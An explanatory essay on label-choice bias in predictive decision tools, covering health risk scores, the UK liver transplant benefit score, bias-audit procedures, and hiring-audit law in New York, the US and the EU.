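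Finally, a risk score passes on a group-linked error when its inputs reveal who belongs to the group, whereas pooled ratings hurt a minority when nothing in the reward model's input distinguishes its members from everyone else. If the college chatbot had a pupil's family income, and its reward model had been trained on ratings labelled by income, it could recommend the Pell Grant to pupils who need it and scholarships to the rest, because answers, unlike places on a care programme, aren't scarce. Adding the information after training may not be enough. When Elle told existing reward models which group to represent, most matched that group's opinions no better, and often worse, than without the instruction.

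## Disagreement over what the right target is

Predicting cost was a mistake in the health algorithm because health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest need. For a health system that only wanted to save money, cost could have been the right thing to predict. The argument's first premise, that the label is not the target, depends on someone having settled what the target is, but often nobody has, or the people affected reject the choice.

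### When the proxy is the real goal

Even a programme meant purely to save money should choose the patients whose spending it can reduce most, rather than those with the highest predicted costs, so total cost would be the wrong label for it too. A patient on dialysis will cost a great deal whether or not a nurse rings every week, while the same calls might greatly reduce spending on a patient who costs less but keeps ending up in the emergency department.

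The defence is also weak if the organisation has described its goal as something other than what the model predicts. Obermeyer testified that developers sell cost models as predictions of "health needs". A developer who does this can hardly answer a complaint about neglected patients by saying that the model was only meant to predict cost.

Sometimes an organisation openly predicts what it wants, and critics object to the goal itself. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, imagines a company that uses an algorithm to promote the employees predicted to add most to profits. It promotes two White employees and passes over two Black colleagues, Lakisha and Jamal. An audit finds that the algorithm predicted that Lakisha would have children and Jamal would look after elderly relatives, which might make them less available outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the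 system is unbiased because it maximises profits, as intended.

The economist is applying a standard definition, under which a firm discriminates if it could earn more by hiring more people from one group and fewer from another. If M is what a job candidate would add to profits, w is the wage, and m(X) is the expected value of M given what the employer knows (X), the most profitable rule is to hire everyone with m(X) > w. A firm that follows this rule does not discriminate under that definition, however unequal the result.

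The chain of shops that ranked job applicants by predicted sales would have benefited from a better label, because sales understated the skill of parents on quiet shifts and the chain was turning away good sellers. Kasy's company has no such reason to change its label. Its predictions of profit may be perfectly accurate, and a new label would help Lakisha and Jamal only if the company wanted something other than profit.

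Kasy proposes judging such decisions by their effect on the welfare of the people subject to them, giving more weight to those who are worse off. By this standard, a critic can object to the company's promotions without finding an error in the model. But someone has to choose the weights, and a company has no obvious reason to adopt them, so the dispute becomes one for regulators and voters.

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, argue that people who disagree about equality can still train the model in the same way. In their theory, a policymaker who wants more equal outcomes should still train the most accurate model possible, then apply a different cutoff to the disadvantaged group. They find that this holds even if the gap between the recorded outcome and the outcome of interest varies by group.

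The advice of Rambachan and colleagues would produce the right list in the earlier example of the skewed proxy, because the proxy ranked the members of group B correctly among themselves and only their cutoff needed lowering, by 0.5. It would have done less for the health algorithm. Cost also misranked patients within each racial group, and a lower cutoff for Black patients would not have identified the sick White patients whom the score missed. Rambachan and colleagues take the recorded outcome as given, so their result does not justify keeping a poor label when a better one is available.

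If the goal is in dispute, an audit can at least record who chose it. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, warn that auditors who start work after an institution has set its objective may certify an unequal policy. They want audits to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains from it, who bears its errors, and who can contest a decision. The institution would have to name its proxies, explain why they represent its goal, and say what alternatives it considered and what would happen without automation.

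Their main example is the health algorithm, though they mistake the 46.5% from the swapping simulation for the effect of a better label. The proposal would still have made it harder to treat the choice of cost as a minor technical matter. It helps less when a company answers the questions honestly and says that its managers chose profit.

### Need and benefit

Obermeyer and colleagues replaced cost with illness as the prediction target. Prioritising patients by illness still assumes that the sickest gain most from extra care. Illness is then a proxy for benefit, and using it can also prioritise the wrong patients.

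In the notation of the child-welfare example, a ranking by need uses E[Y(0) | X], the expected harm without help. A ranking by benefit uses E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], the expected reduction in harm, where Y(1) is the harm a person would suffer with help. The two can disagree sharply, as in this invented programme with two places:

| Patient | Chance of a hospital stay without help | With help | Reduction |
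|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced heart failure | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Diabetes, often misses medication | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| Asthma, no regular doctor | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Mild high blood pressure | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

Giving the places to the two patients at greatest risk would prevent an average of 0.30 hospital stays, compared with 0.45 if the places went to the patients with diabetes and asthma. The patient with heart failure is the sickest of the four, but a nurse can do little to keep them out of hospital.

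Wang, Kapoor and colleagues give an example from education in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). A model may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra support will achieve little if the student is leaving to move to another city. The same support could make a large difference to a student who is struggling with the work.

Some economists have argued that many decisions need only a prediction. Their standard example is whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the rain, and everybody knows what an umbrella does, so a forecast is enough. Wang and colleagues reply that few real decisions are like this. They say they found no case in their own research where one could identify the best intervention without studying cause and effect.

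Predicting benefit, however, requires an experiment or assumptions about why some people received help and others didn't. Wang and colleagues add that the results may apply only to the setting that produced them, and that some outcomes, such as whether a borrower repays a loan, take years to appear. An organisation could therefore choose patients better with a precise estimate of need than with a poor estimate of benefit.

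Many people would also object on moral grounds that the patient with heart failure has the strongest claim because that patient is worst off, even if giving the places to others would prevent more hospital stays. Benefit also depends on how the programme works. If its nurses see patients only at a clinic, people without transport will gain less, and a model that predicts benefit accurately will rank them low. The organisation might do better to send the nurses to them.

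### Targets that nobody can define

Merit is harder to define than need or benefit. It could mean what a university applicant has achieved, what grades they will get, or how much they have managed with a bad school and little money. Kasy describes a university that predicts applicants' grades and uses different cutoffs for different demographic groups, partly to correct for the historical underrepresentation of minority students. After a White applicant complains, an auditor finds bias because the university treated applicants with the same predicted grades differently. That finding makes sense only if merit means predicted grades, which is the point in dispute.

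People can also disagree about what makes a defendant "dangerous". Suppose one defendant has a 40% chance of shoplifting before trial, and another has a 3% chance of seriously injuring someone. Which of them is more dangerous depends on how much worse an injury is than a theft, and even a perfect record of every crime would not show that. A developer who trains a model to predict "any new offence" is treating the two crimes as equally serious, which few judges would accept if asked.

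Wang and colleagues think that problems like these undermine a whole class of systems. They use "predictive optimisation" for any use of machine learning that predicts a person's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight consequential ones in detail, including tools for pre-trial detention, child welfare, hiring and credit. They tested each against seven objections:

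- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, as with the student who is moving away.
- The label differs from what the organisation cares about.
- The training data do not match the people the model will judge.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict accurately.
- Technical fixes cannot remove unequal performance between groups.
- People have no practical way to contest a decision.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

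They report at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases. They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that a developer should have to justify a system before using it, whereas critics currently have to show that it does harm.

The evidence is uneven. For the life-insurance tool, all seven entries rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, such as a study of a similar product or the researchers' own reasoning. The researchers chose the eight cases for their importance and the amount of documentation, so the cases can't show how common these faults are. They also accept that the need for justification varies, and would ask much less of a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday than of a court that locks people up.

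One reply is that human decision-makers face the same vagueness with less scrutiny. A judge who detains someone as dangerous doesn't have to put a number on how much worse an injury is than a theft. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased, and say it doesn't require even a rough statement of goals. Written rules have faults too, because policymakers seldom test whether a rule achieves its purpose, and an organised interest group can get a favoured category added to it.

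Rambachan and colleagues offer a formal version of this reply. In their model, some employers are prejudiced, and a regulator can't tell which because it doesn't know what predicts a worker's productivity. If employers have to disclose their data, training method and decision rule, the regulator learns this and can make prejudiced and unprejudiced employers hire the same way. Discrimination then falls to zero, which never happens in the model when humans make the decisions.

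This is a strong answer to the worry about hidden prejudice if disclosure is complete, but it rarely is. DWP, for example, still withholds the details of the data behind its fraud model. The answer is much weaker when the target is contested, because the model assumes that the regulator and the unprejudiced firms already agree about which outcomes are good. Wang and colleagues accept that formal systems can make discrimination easier to see, but they worry that software applies one definition of fairness everywhere, whereas people who decide case by case can keep arguing about what fairness requires.

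### Britain's liver-offering score

Donated livers are scarce, and people die waiting for one, so someone has to rank the patients. Most countries have traditionally ranked them by urgency, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. In March 2018 Britain began to rank most adults by how much they would benefit from the particular liver on offer.

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs transplant services in the UK, gives two aims for the change in its *National Liver Offering Scheme*: to gain more years of life from transplanted livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. It had reason to expect both. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues used national records to build separate models of survival on the waiting list and after a transplant, then simulated allocation by each model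 alone and by the two combined. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and gave the population the most years of life.

The Transplant Benefit Score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. NHS Blood and Transplant defines it as the area between two survival curves over five years:

score = ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₀(t) dt

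S₁(t) is the probability that the patient is alive t years after receiving this liver, and S₀(t) is the probability that the patient is alive after t more years on the waiting list. Each integral is the number of years, out of the next five, that the patient can expect to live. The developers chose five years because they had no data for longer periods.

The table shows what this does to two invented patients.

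| | Aged 30 | Aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived out of the next five, with the transplant | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Years lived out of the next five, without it | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| **Score** | **1.6** | **2.5** |
| Total years left, with the transplant | 30 | 14 |
| Total years left, without it | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| **Total years gained** | **25.6** | **11.8** |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain why. Younger patients tend to survive longer without a transplant, and the decades they would gain from one fall outside the five years that the score counts. Most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant. Because that figure varies so little, a score designed to rank patients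 by benefit mostly ranks them by need, meaning how soon they would die without a liver.

A patient group had warned of this in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Narayanan and colleagues recount the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, which the Financial Times reported in November 2023. She found out about the score by accident, and learned that doctors could not override it and patients could not appeal. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

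That is one doctor's description, but a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues is consistent with it. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, quotes the study's main finding. The score predicted more benefit for older patients, including some not ill enough to join the British waiting list, than for many younger patients with severe disease.

The five-year limit is a serious fault if the aim is to gain years of life, but the score is much closer to the right measure if the aim is to prevent deaths in the near future. In that case, it may be reasonable for a 30-year-old who can survive longer to wait. NHS Blood and Transplant had adopted both aims, which conflict when a younger patient can wait longer but would gain more years of life.

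The scheme's record on deaths is fairly good. After it began, livers went to older patients more often, and death rates became more equal across age groups. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years without worsening survival after transplant. The later figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that between 6% and 12% of patients, depending on the year, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. Some of the change may also be due to offering livers nationally instead of by region, which began at the same time.

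A longer horizon would help younger patients, but the evidence on how much they gain is less simple than the invented example. In *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, patients aged 18 to 29 who had a transplant lived an average of 4.9 years longer than patients of the same age who did not. The gain was 6.4 years at ages 30 to 49, 6.3 at 50 to 69, and 3.7 at 70 and over. The youngest adults gained less than the middle-aged because they survived longer without a transplant. However, the study, like the score, measures survival only up to a fixed point, so it leaves out the later decades of a young patient's life.

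Wang and colleagues report that policymakers rejected a kidney transplant score based on years of life gained, partly because it would have given patients less reason to look after their kidneys. Under the score, people whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant.

Some patients want the scheme to count suffering as well as survival. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood. Its joint statement includes a patient with a related disease whose constant itching made sleep almost impossible and who waited two years for a liver. That patient was on the list for "variant syndromes", a category for people whose need for a transplant the score measures poorly. The scheme sets aside for this group a random tenth of the livers that reach this stage, 491 out of 4,910 in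 its first seven and a half years. This is a compromise between two targets, and nobody can derive the one-tenth figure from survival data.

The authorities have been quicker to correct the model's predictions than its target. The first version predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it, so patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score for most of the first three years. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates in October 2022 to address this, but kept the five-year limit.

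It then held a formal review of the scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the review's draft report in September 2025, shows that the draft went much further. The draft linked the long waits of patients with the disease to the way the score uses age, and recommended that a new scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed a score based on need that would include measures of quality of life as well as clinical factors, an appeals process that would start immediately, and a tool for calculating patients' scores.

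In the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 and January 2026, Derek Manas of NHS Blood and Transplant announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-authored the 2024 study that found the score favoured older patients. The change will take time, and *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in July 2026, still describes the benefit score as the current method.

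If the new scheme follows the draft, Britain will move from predicted benefit back towards need, but will define need more broadly than the risk of death. The designers will then have to measure quality of life across very different liver diseases, and according to the draft, few validated tools exist for this.

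## Auditing a model against a better measure of its target

Once an organisation has decided what a model should find, it can compare the model's scores with a measure that is closer to that target than the label is. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, by Obermeyer and colleagues, sets out a procedure for this in which an organisation lists its models, screens each one, repairs or withdraws those that fail, and makes someone responsible for later checks. The examples come from health care, but the team has also applied the lessons in financial technology and criminal justice.

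### Listing the models and their labels

The list should include any tool that produces a number to inform a decision, whether it is a neural network or a points score that doctors add up by hand. Staff often don't think of such tools as algorithms, so the *Playbook* recommends asking open questions about how people make decisions and searching databases for field names that contain words like "score", "risk" or "index".

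For each model, the auditor writes down the target, the label and a guess at the risk of bias. Finding the label can take some work. In the *Playbook*'s running example, the head of a health system's population health team describes a model as a "risk engine" and, when the auditor asks which variable it predicts, answers "risk". The auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that the model predicts next year's medical costs.

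The auditor identifies the target by asking how the team uses the scores. The team puts the highest-scoring patients into a programme of extra help, so the target is a need for care that this help could meet.

Anyone who guesses that the risk is high should explain why people with the same level of the target would have different labels. For the chain of shops, the entry might list skill with customers as the target, first-year sales as the label, and a high risk of bias because parents of young children work the quieter shifts. The auditor then screens the high-risk models first.

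### Plotting the score against the target

The auditor next chooses which groups to compare. The law protects some groups, such as those defined by race or sex, but people who know the service may suspect that the model mis-prioritises others, such as rural patients or those who speak little English. An organisation that has no record of race can estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates are good enough to compare groups but unreliable for individuals.

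The main diagnostic is a graph:

1. Rank everyone by score and divide them into bands, such as percentiles or tenths.
2. In each band, work out the average of the better measure separately for each group.
3. Plot the score bands along the horizontal axis and these averages up the vertical axis, with one line per group and error bars.
4. Mark the cutoff.

An auditor can draw the graph twice, first with the label on the vertical axis and then with the better measure of the target. If the groups' lines separate on the first graph, the model predicts its own label badly for one group, and better data might fix it. If the lines coincide on the first graph but separate on the second, as they roughly did for cost and illness in the health algorithm, the label is the most likely cause. Random errors in the label would not explain the gap, because they would average out within each group.

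The first graph is useless when the score is itself the measurement, such as a supervisor's rating, because each person's score and label are the same number. In that case, noise alone can create a gap between groups on the second graph if their average levels of the target differ.

On the second graph, the vertical gap between the groups at the cutoff shows how much higher the target must be for members of one group to get a place. A horizontal line across the graph shows who loses out. Suppose the cutoff is at the 97th percentile, and members of group B at the 92nd are as ill as other people at the 97th. Members of B between those percentiles are then typically at least as ill as others who just get in, but the programme leaves them out. A gap far below the cutoff matters less if nobody uses those scores.

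The gap could also be due to chance. Suppose 1,000 patients score above the cutoff, and 150 of them belong to B. Those 150 have an average of 4.6 chronic conditions and the other 850 have 3.9, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The standard error of the gap is

2 × √(1/150 + 1/850) ≈ 0.18

so the 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.7 runs from about 0.35 to 1.05. With a tenth as many patients, it would run from −0.4 to 1.8. A small clinic that finds no significant gap has therefore learned very little, and would do better to pool its data with other users of the same model.

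The *Playbook* suggests comparing each group's average across everyone above the cutoff, which is simple but can mislead. Suppose each person's score exactly equals their number of conditions. If most of the selected members of B score 6 and most of the other selected patients score 4, the selected members of B will have more conditions on average, even though the model has ranked everyone correctly. Comparing people with nearly the same score, close to the cutoff, avoids this problem but leaves fewer people to compare.

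### Why several imperfect measures are better than one

The better measure will have errors of its own. If its average error is m(B) for group B and m(O) for everyone else, then

gap on the graph = true gap + m(B) − m(O)

Suppose members of B at the cutoff really have 1.0 more chronic conditions than others with the same score, but doctors overlook 0.3 more conditions in B. The graph then shows a gap of only 0.7. If doctors overlooked 1.0 more, the lines would coincide and the model would appear sound.

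The *Playbook* therefore advises auditors to repeat the graph with several measures, leaving the scores unchanged. Ideally, the measures should have different sources of error. For example, diagnoses miss people who haven't seen a doctor, while a household health survey can be skewed by who agrees to take part and how honestly they answer. If both show a gap in the same direction, the gap is less likely to come from a fault in either measure.

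Ten measures are much less useful if they all depend on people seeing a doctor, as the hospital study's measures did, because they may all miss the same people.

### Changing the label and comparing who is selected

A second test shows how much the choice of label matters. The auditor trains two or more models on the same people, with the same inputs and method, and changes only the label. The auditor then uses each model to fill the same number of places and compares the groups selected. In the hospital data, changing the label from total cost to active chronic conditions almost doubled the Black share of the top group.

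An organisation that bought its model usually can't retrain it. But an auditor who knows the label can build a rough copy, as the hospital researchers did when they trained their own cost model.

Because nothing else changes, any difference beyond chance must come from the label. But the test doesn't show which label is better, because a label that overstated B's need would also raise B's share. To find out, the auditor needs a measure that neither model was trained on, and only has to apply it to the people on whom the models disagree.

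In an invented example, a cost model and a health model each fill 300 places and agree on 200 people. Later blood tests find serious illness in 30 of the 100 people whom only the cost model chose, and in 45 of the 100 whom only the health model chose. The health model's list includes 15 more seriously ill people. Because the models disagree on so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 28 percentage points, so the auditor would want more data before saying how large the improvement is.

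If the groups hardly change, the original label is not necessarily sound, because both labels could overlook the same patients.

### Emergency triage and the choice of metric

How an audit should be scored depends on how the organisation uses the prediction. Places on a care programme are expensive, and giving one to someone who doesn't need it denies it to someone who does. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore judge models that allocate these places mainly by calibration for need.

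Emergency triage decides who gets a rapid first assessment. Assessing a patient who turns out to be stable takes fairly few resources, and the medical team can then move on to someone else. Leaving a patient with a critical condition in the waiting room is far more serious. The researchers who audited the Emergency Severity Index, the triage tool described earlier, therefore paid particular attention to the share of critical cases it missed.

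An invented example shows why the metric matters:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with a critical condition | 100 | 100 |
| Patients sent for rapid assessment | 200 | 140 |
| Critical cases among those sent | 90 | 63 |
| Share of those sent who were critical | 45% | 45% |
| Critical cases missed | 10% | 37% |

The patients sent for rapid assessment were equally ill in both groups, so an auditor who looked only at them would miss the failure. Among the patients left to wait, 1.3% in group A and 4.3% in group B had a critical condition.

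Counting missed cases requires a list of all the cases the index should have caught, like the one the hospital's doctors and nurses drew up. If they had based the list on the resources each patient later used, they would have been testing the index against part of its own label.

Unequal miss rates do not prove that the label is wrong, because they can also arise when more people in one group are close to the cutoff, as in the earlier example of noisy test scores. In the triage audit, the hospital already doubted the label because it includes resource use.

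### Repairing or withdrawing the model

The *Playbook*'s first remedy is to retrain the model on one of the measures that exposed the problem. Retraining the health algorithm on a label that combined health and cost removed 84% of the measured bias. The auditor then redraws the graph with the new scores. At least one measure should stay out of the training data, because a model will do well on the measure it has learned to predict.

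Sometimes the records contain no suitable label. One of the *Playbook* team's partners wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with diabetes whose blood sugar was high. A common approach is to train a model on all patients to predict who will have a high reading. This treats patients without a reading as if their blood sugar were normal, even though some of them have very high blood sugar and no regular doctor.

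The partner instead trained a model only on patients who had been tested, used it to score everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to the highest-scoring patients who had never been tested. Early results suggested that these patients were disproportionately people of colour and people from lower-income neighbourhoods.

Training only on tested patients assumes that untested patients with the same inputs have similar blood sugar. That may be wrong, since doctors tend to test people they are worried about. The kit results can correct the model where it scores untested patients too high, but they can't identify patients it wrongly scores low, because those patients never receive a kit. Sending a small share of the kits to randomly chosen untested patients would help find them.

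Other organisations may be able to buy data, such as insurance claims from a wider population, but more claims will not help if claims measure the wrong thing. If no repair works well enough, the *Playbook* advises suspending or abandoning the model. The organisation will by then have written down its target, which it can use to choose a replacement. It should also audit whatever it uses instead, since an older points score or an informal rule can have the same fault.

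The last step is to put someone in charge. The *Playbook* recommends a senior executive, advised by a varied group that includes people from the affected communities. This person keeps the list of models up to date, decides when to repeat an audit and responds to complaints. Staff should be able to complain without fear of reprisal. New equipment or a new group of patients can change how a model performs, so one audit is not enough.

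The written record should cover the target, the label, the training data, and the model's performance on both outcomes for each group. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) give more detailed advice on the data in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, which makes 29 recommendations with input from more than 350 people from 58 countries. They advise treating a lack of stated limitations as a limitation itself, because every dataset has some.

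Most of the evidence for the whole procedure comes from the *Playbook* team's own work with partner organisations. It shows that the audit can find faults, but not how often organisations find and fix them when they follow the steps on their own.

### Predicting depression from screening results

*Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) is a second example of choosing a better label, and it shows that the results can be hard to interpret. Many earlier models of depression after childbirth used recorded diagnoses or prescriptions as the label, and women from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to receive either. The paper cites one such model that predicted higher risk for White women than for Black women, even after its developers had tried to correct the bias.

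Wong and colleagues trained their models on the results of screening questionnaires instead. Their hospital, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, routinely screens all patients after a live birth, so the label doesn't depend on who seeks help. They used records of 19,430 patients from 2020 to 2023. The hospital switched questionnaires in 2022, so they analysed the results from each questionnaire separately. They counted a patient as positive if she reported suicidal thoughts or reached a fairly low cutoff score. The models predicted this from information in ordinary hospital records, such as age, race, type of insurance, birth complications and previous diagnoses.

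The models were only modestly accurate, scoring between 0.61 and 0.635 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Some models trained on diagnoses and prescriptions had scored much higher, but part of that accuracy may have come from predicting who gets a diagnosis.

The new models did not underrate minority patients compared with non-Hispanic White patients. Among patients who screened positive, the models missed minority patients less often, by 18 percentage points on average. They also flagged minority patients more often, by 24 points.

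Judging by the second figure, the models seem to have exaggerated a real difference between the groups. Minority patients screened positive more often, with odds 47% higher on one questionnaire and 38% higher on the other, but odds ratios of that size imply a difference of at most about 10 percentage points between the groups' positive rates. The models therefore probably gave minority patients more false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a false alarm, since one that leads to a conversation with a nurse does much less harm than an untreated depression.

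The choice of metric may also explain a disagreement with an earlier Chicago study, whose models predicted results on one of the same questionnaires. Its researchers judged bias by overall accuracy and concluded that the models were biased against Black and Latina women. Wong and colleagues, who judged bias by missed cases, suggest that the Chicago models may also have missed fewer minority patients while giving them more false alarms.

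Wong and colleagues then tried reweighing, a standard fairness technique that gives some training records more weight so that the outcome no longer appears linked to race. It cut the difference in how often the models flagged minority and White patients from 24 points to 2. But the models, which had missed minority patients less often than White patients, now missed them about 2 points more often. The researchers warn that reweighing could bring back the bias against minority patients, because the difference in flagging that it removed was at least partly real.

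The study can't show how much the new label helped, because the researchers did not train a comparison model on the same patients' diagnoses. They compared their results with other teams' models, which used different hospitals and inputs. The label-choice test would have measured the label's effect directly.

It also does not show how well the models find depression, because the researchers counted missed cases against the same questionnaires that served as the label. They cite evidence that low-income Black women report milder symptoms on such questionnaires than other women with equivalent diagnoses. If that happened here, the models missed more depressed Black patients than the researchers counted. Checking this would require clinical interviews with a sample of patients, including some who screened negative.

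### Would a legally required audit catch a wrong target?

*To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, published by Brookings and written by the *Playbook*'s team, proposes a simple test for regulators. A regulator would ask what information a model should ideally provide, and whether it provides that information accurately, both overall and for protected groups. The regulator could check this accuracy by comparing the model's scores with a record of the outcome that matters. This wouldn't require seeing how the model works, so the developer could keep its trade secrets.

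New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers in the city to have an independent auditor check certain automated hiring and promotion tools every year, and to publish a summary of the results. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the law was the first of its kind in the world when the city implemented it in July 2023.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies how to calculate a tool's "impact ratio" for each sex and racial or ethnic group. The auditor divides the share of the group that the tool selects by the highest such share for any group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The rule sets no minimum for the ratio.

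One of the rule's examples is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". It puts 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women above the median score, so women's rate is 0.82 times men's. The auditor can complete the audit without asking what "culture fit" means or whether people who have it are better at the job.

In the earlier example of a programme with places for 3% of people, the skewed proxy gives group B a ratio of 0.30. The median version gives 0.64, which greatly understates the disparity at the real cutoff. In the variation where B's greater need hides the proxy's error, the ratio is 1.00, although B still gets fewer places than it should. A model with the right target can also have a low ratio if the groups really differ in what it measures.

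The audit would not directly catch the shop chain's mistake either, because it doesn't compare parents with other applicants. Many tools also fall outside the rule, which applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak but may be improving. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The department that enforces the law has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect more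 aggressive enforcement and to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement would produce more impact ratios but no new information about the targets the tools predict.

Courts applying American employment law have traditionally come closer to checking whether a hiring criterion measures what the job requires. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that set a minimum height and weight for recruits. The *Playbook* presents this as a ruling against proxies, because the prisons used size to stand in for strength when they could have tested strength itself. The Court's objection was slightly narrower. The state had offered no evidence that height and weight were related to the strength the job required, so an employer with such evidence might have been allowed to keep a proxy.

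Under this approach, someone challenging a hiring practice must first show that it causes a significant disparity. The employer must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, and the challenger can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. A wrong label could be discovered at either of the last two stages, but only if there is a disparity and someone brings a case.

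The federal government is now trying to narrow this route. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes a June 2026 Justice Department opinion on Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines. The department concluded that selection procedures are "presumptively job-related" and that only irrational or arbitrary practices can create disparate impact liability. A model that ranks shop staff by predicted sales would easily meet that standard. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines. New York City's audit calculations are consistent with EEOC guidelines but are part of the city's own rule, so rescinding the guidelines would not automatically end the audits.

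The opinion does not bind the courts, and even on its terms a label-choice test could help a challenger. The department would require proof that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would serve the employer equally well. Changing only the label can show the cause, and if the relabelled model also finds better sellers, it is such an alternative. According to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*, the government objects that the guidelines effectively pressured employers to consider race. A new label changes who gets selected without using race as an input or setting different cutoffs.

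The US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a separate rule for health care in 2024, under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. The rule prohibits discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. It also requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

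The duty to look for risky tools therefore depends on a model's inputs. The health algorithm would have fallen under it because it used age and sex, though its fault had little to do with either. Removing those two inputs could take a cost model outside the duty, even though it would still predict cost. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but someone would first have to discover the problem.

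The European Union's AI Act, also adopted in 2024, comes closest to requiring the *Playbook*'s table of targets and labels. Its "high-risk" category includes systems for hiring, credit scoring, deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and emergency triage. Developers of these systems must record their assumptions about what the data should measure, document what the system optimises for, and examine the data for bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

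An inspector who read such a file could see that a model offered as a measure of need predicts cost. But in most of these areas, developers assess their own compliance, and the Act does not specifically require them to test the scores against a better measure of the target. A developer who believed cost was a good measure of need could record that assumption, test the model against cost and find nothing wrong.

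## Auditing a model when the target cannot be observed

Nobody has a full record of who commits crimes, and an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. An auditor in policing or hiring therefore cannot plot scores against a trusted measure of the target, because every available measure may share the label's error. The auditor can still run several useful checks, but each depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with the same data.

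### Testing for an outcome the model should not predict

Coston proposes a falsification test for models whose target cannot be observed. The auditor names one or more acceptable proxies for the target, such as grades, and an impermissible outcome that the model should not predict, such as race or gender. This is possible even when the target is disputed, since people who disagree about what makes a good law student can still agree that race does not. The model passes if it predicts the acceptable proxies better than the impermissible outcome. The auditor has to assume that the acceptable proxies are closer to the target than the impermissible outcome is.

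The test compares losses, which are penalties for inaccurate predictions. A common choice is log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. A prediction of 90% costs 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. Write L(Z) for the loss on the impermissible outcome and L(Yⱼ) for the loss on acceptable proxy j. Loss discriminance holds if

E[L(Z)] > E[L(Yⱼ)] for every j

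Coston tried the test on law school records, with a model that used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam.

Using the raw scores would make this comparison misleading. About half the students had above-median grades, but 93% were White. If an auditor read a score of 50% as the chance that a student was White, the model would seem bad at predicting race, even if White students nearly always had the higher scores. Coston therefore calibrates the scores separately for each outcome, using a held-out set of students to estimate how likely the outcome is at each score. The losses then reflect how well someone could predict each outcome from the score.

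The test ranks the four losses for each student. Gender was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for 2.4%, so the model passed for gender. Race was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students, so the model failed for race. A second model, which Coston trained to hide race, failed too. Without the calibration step, both models would have passed for race.

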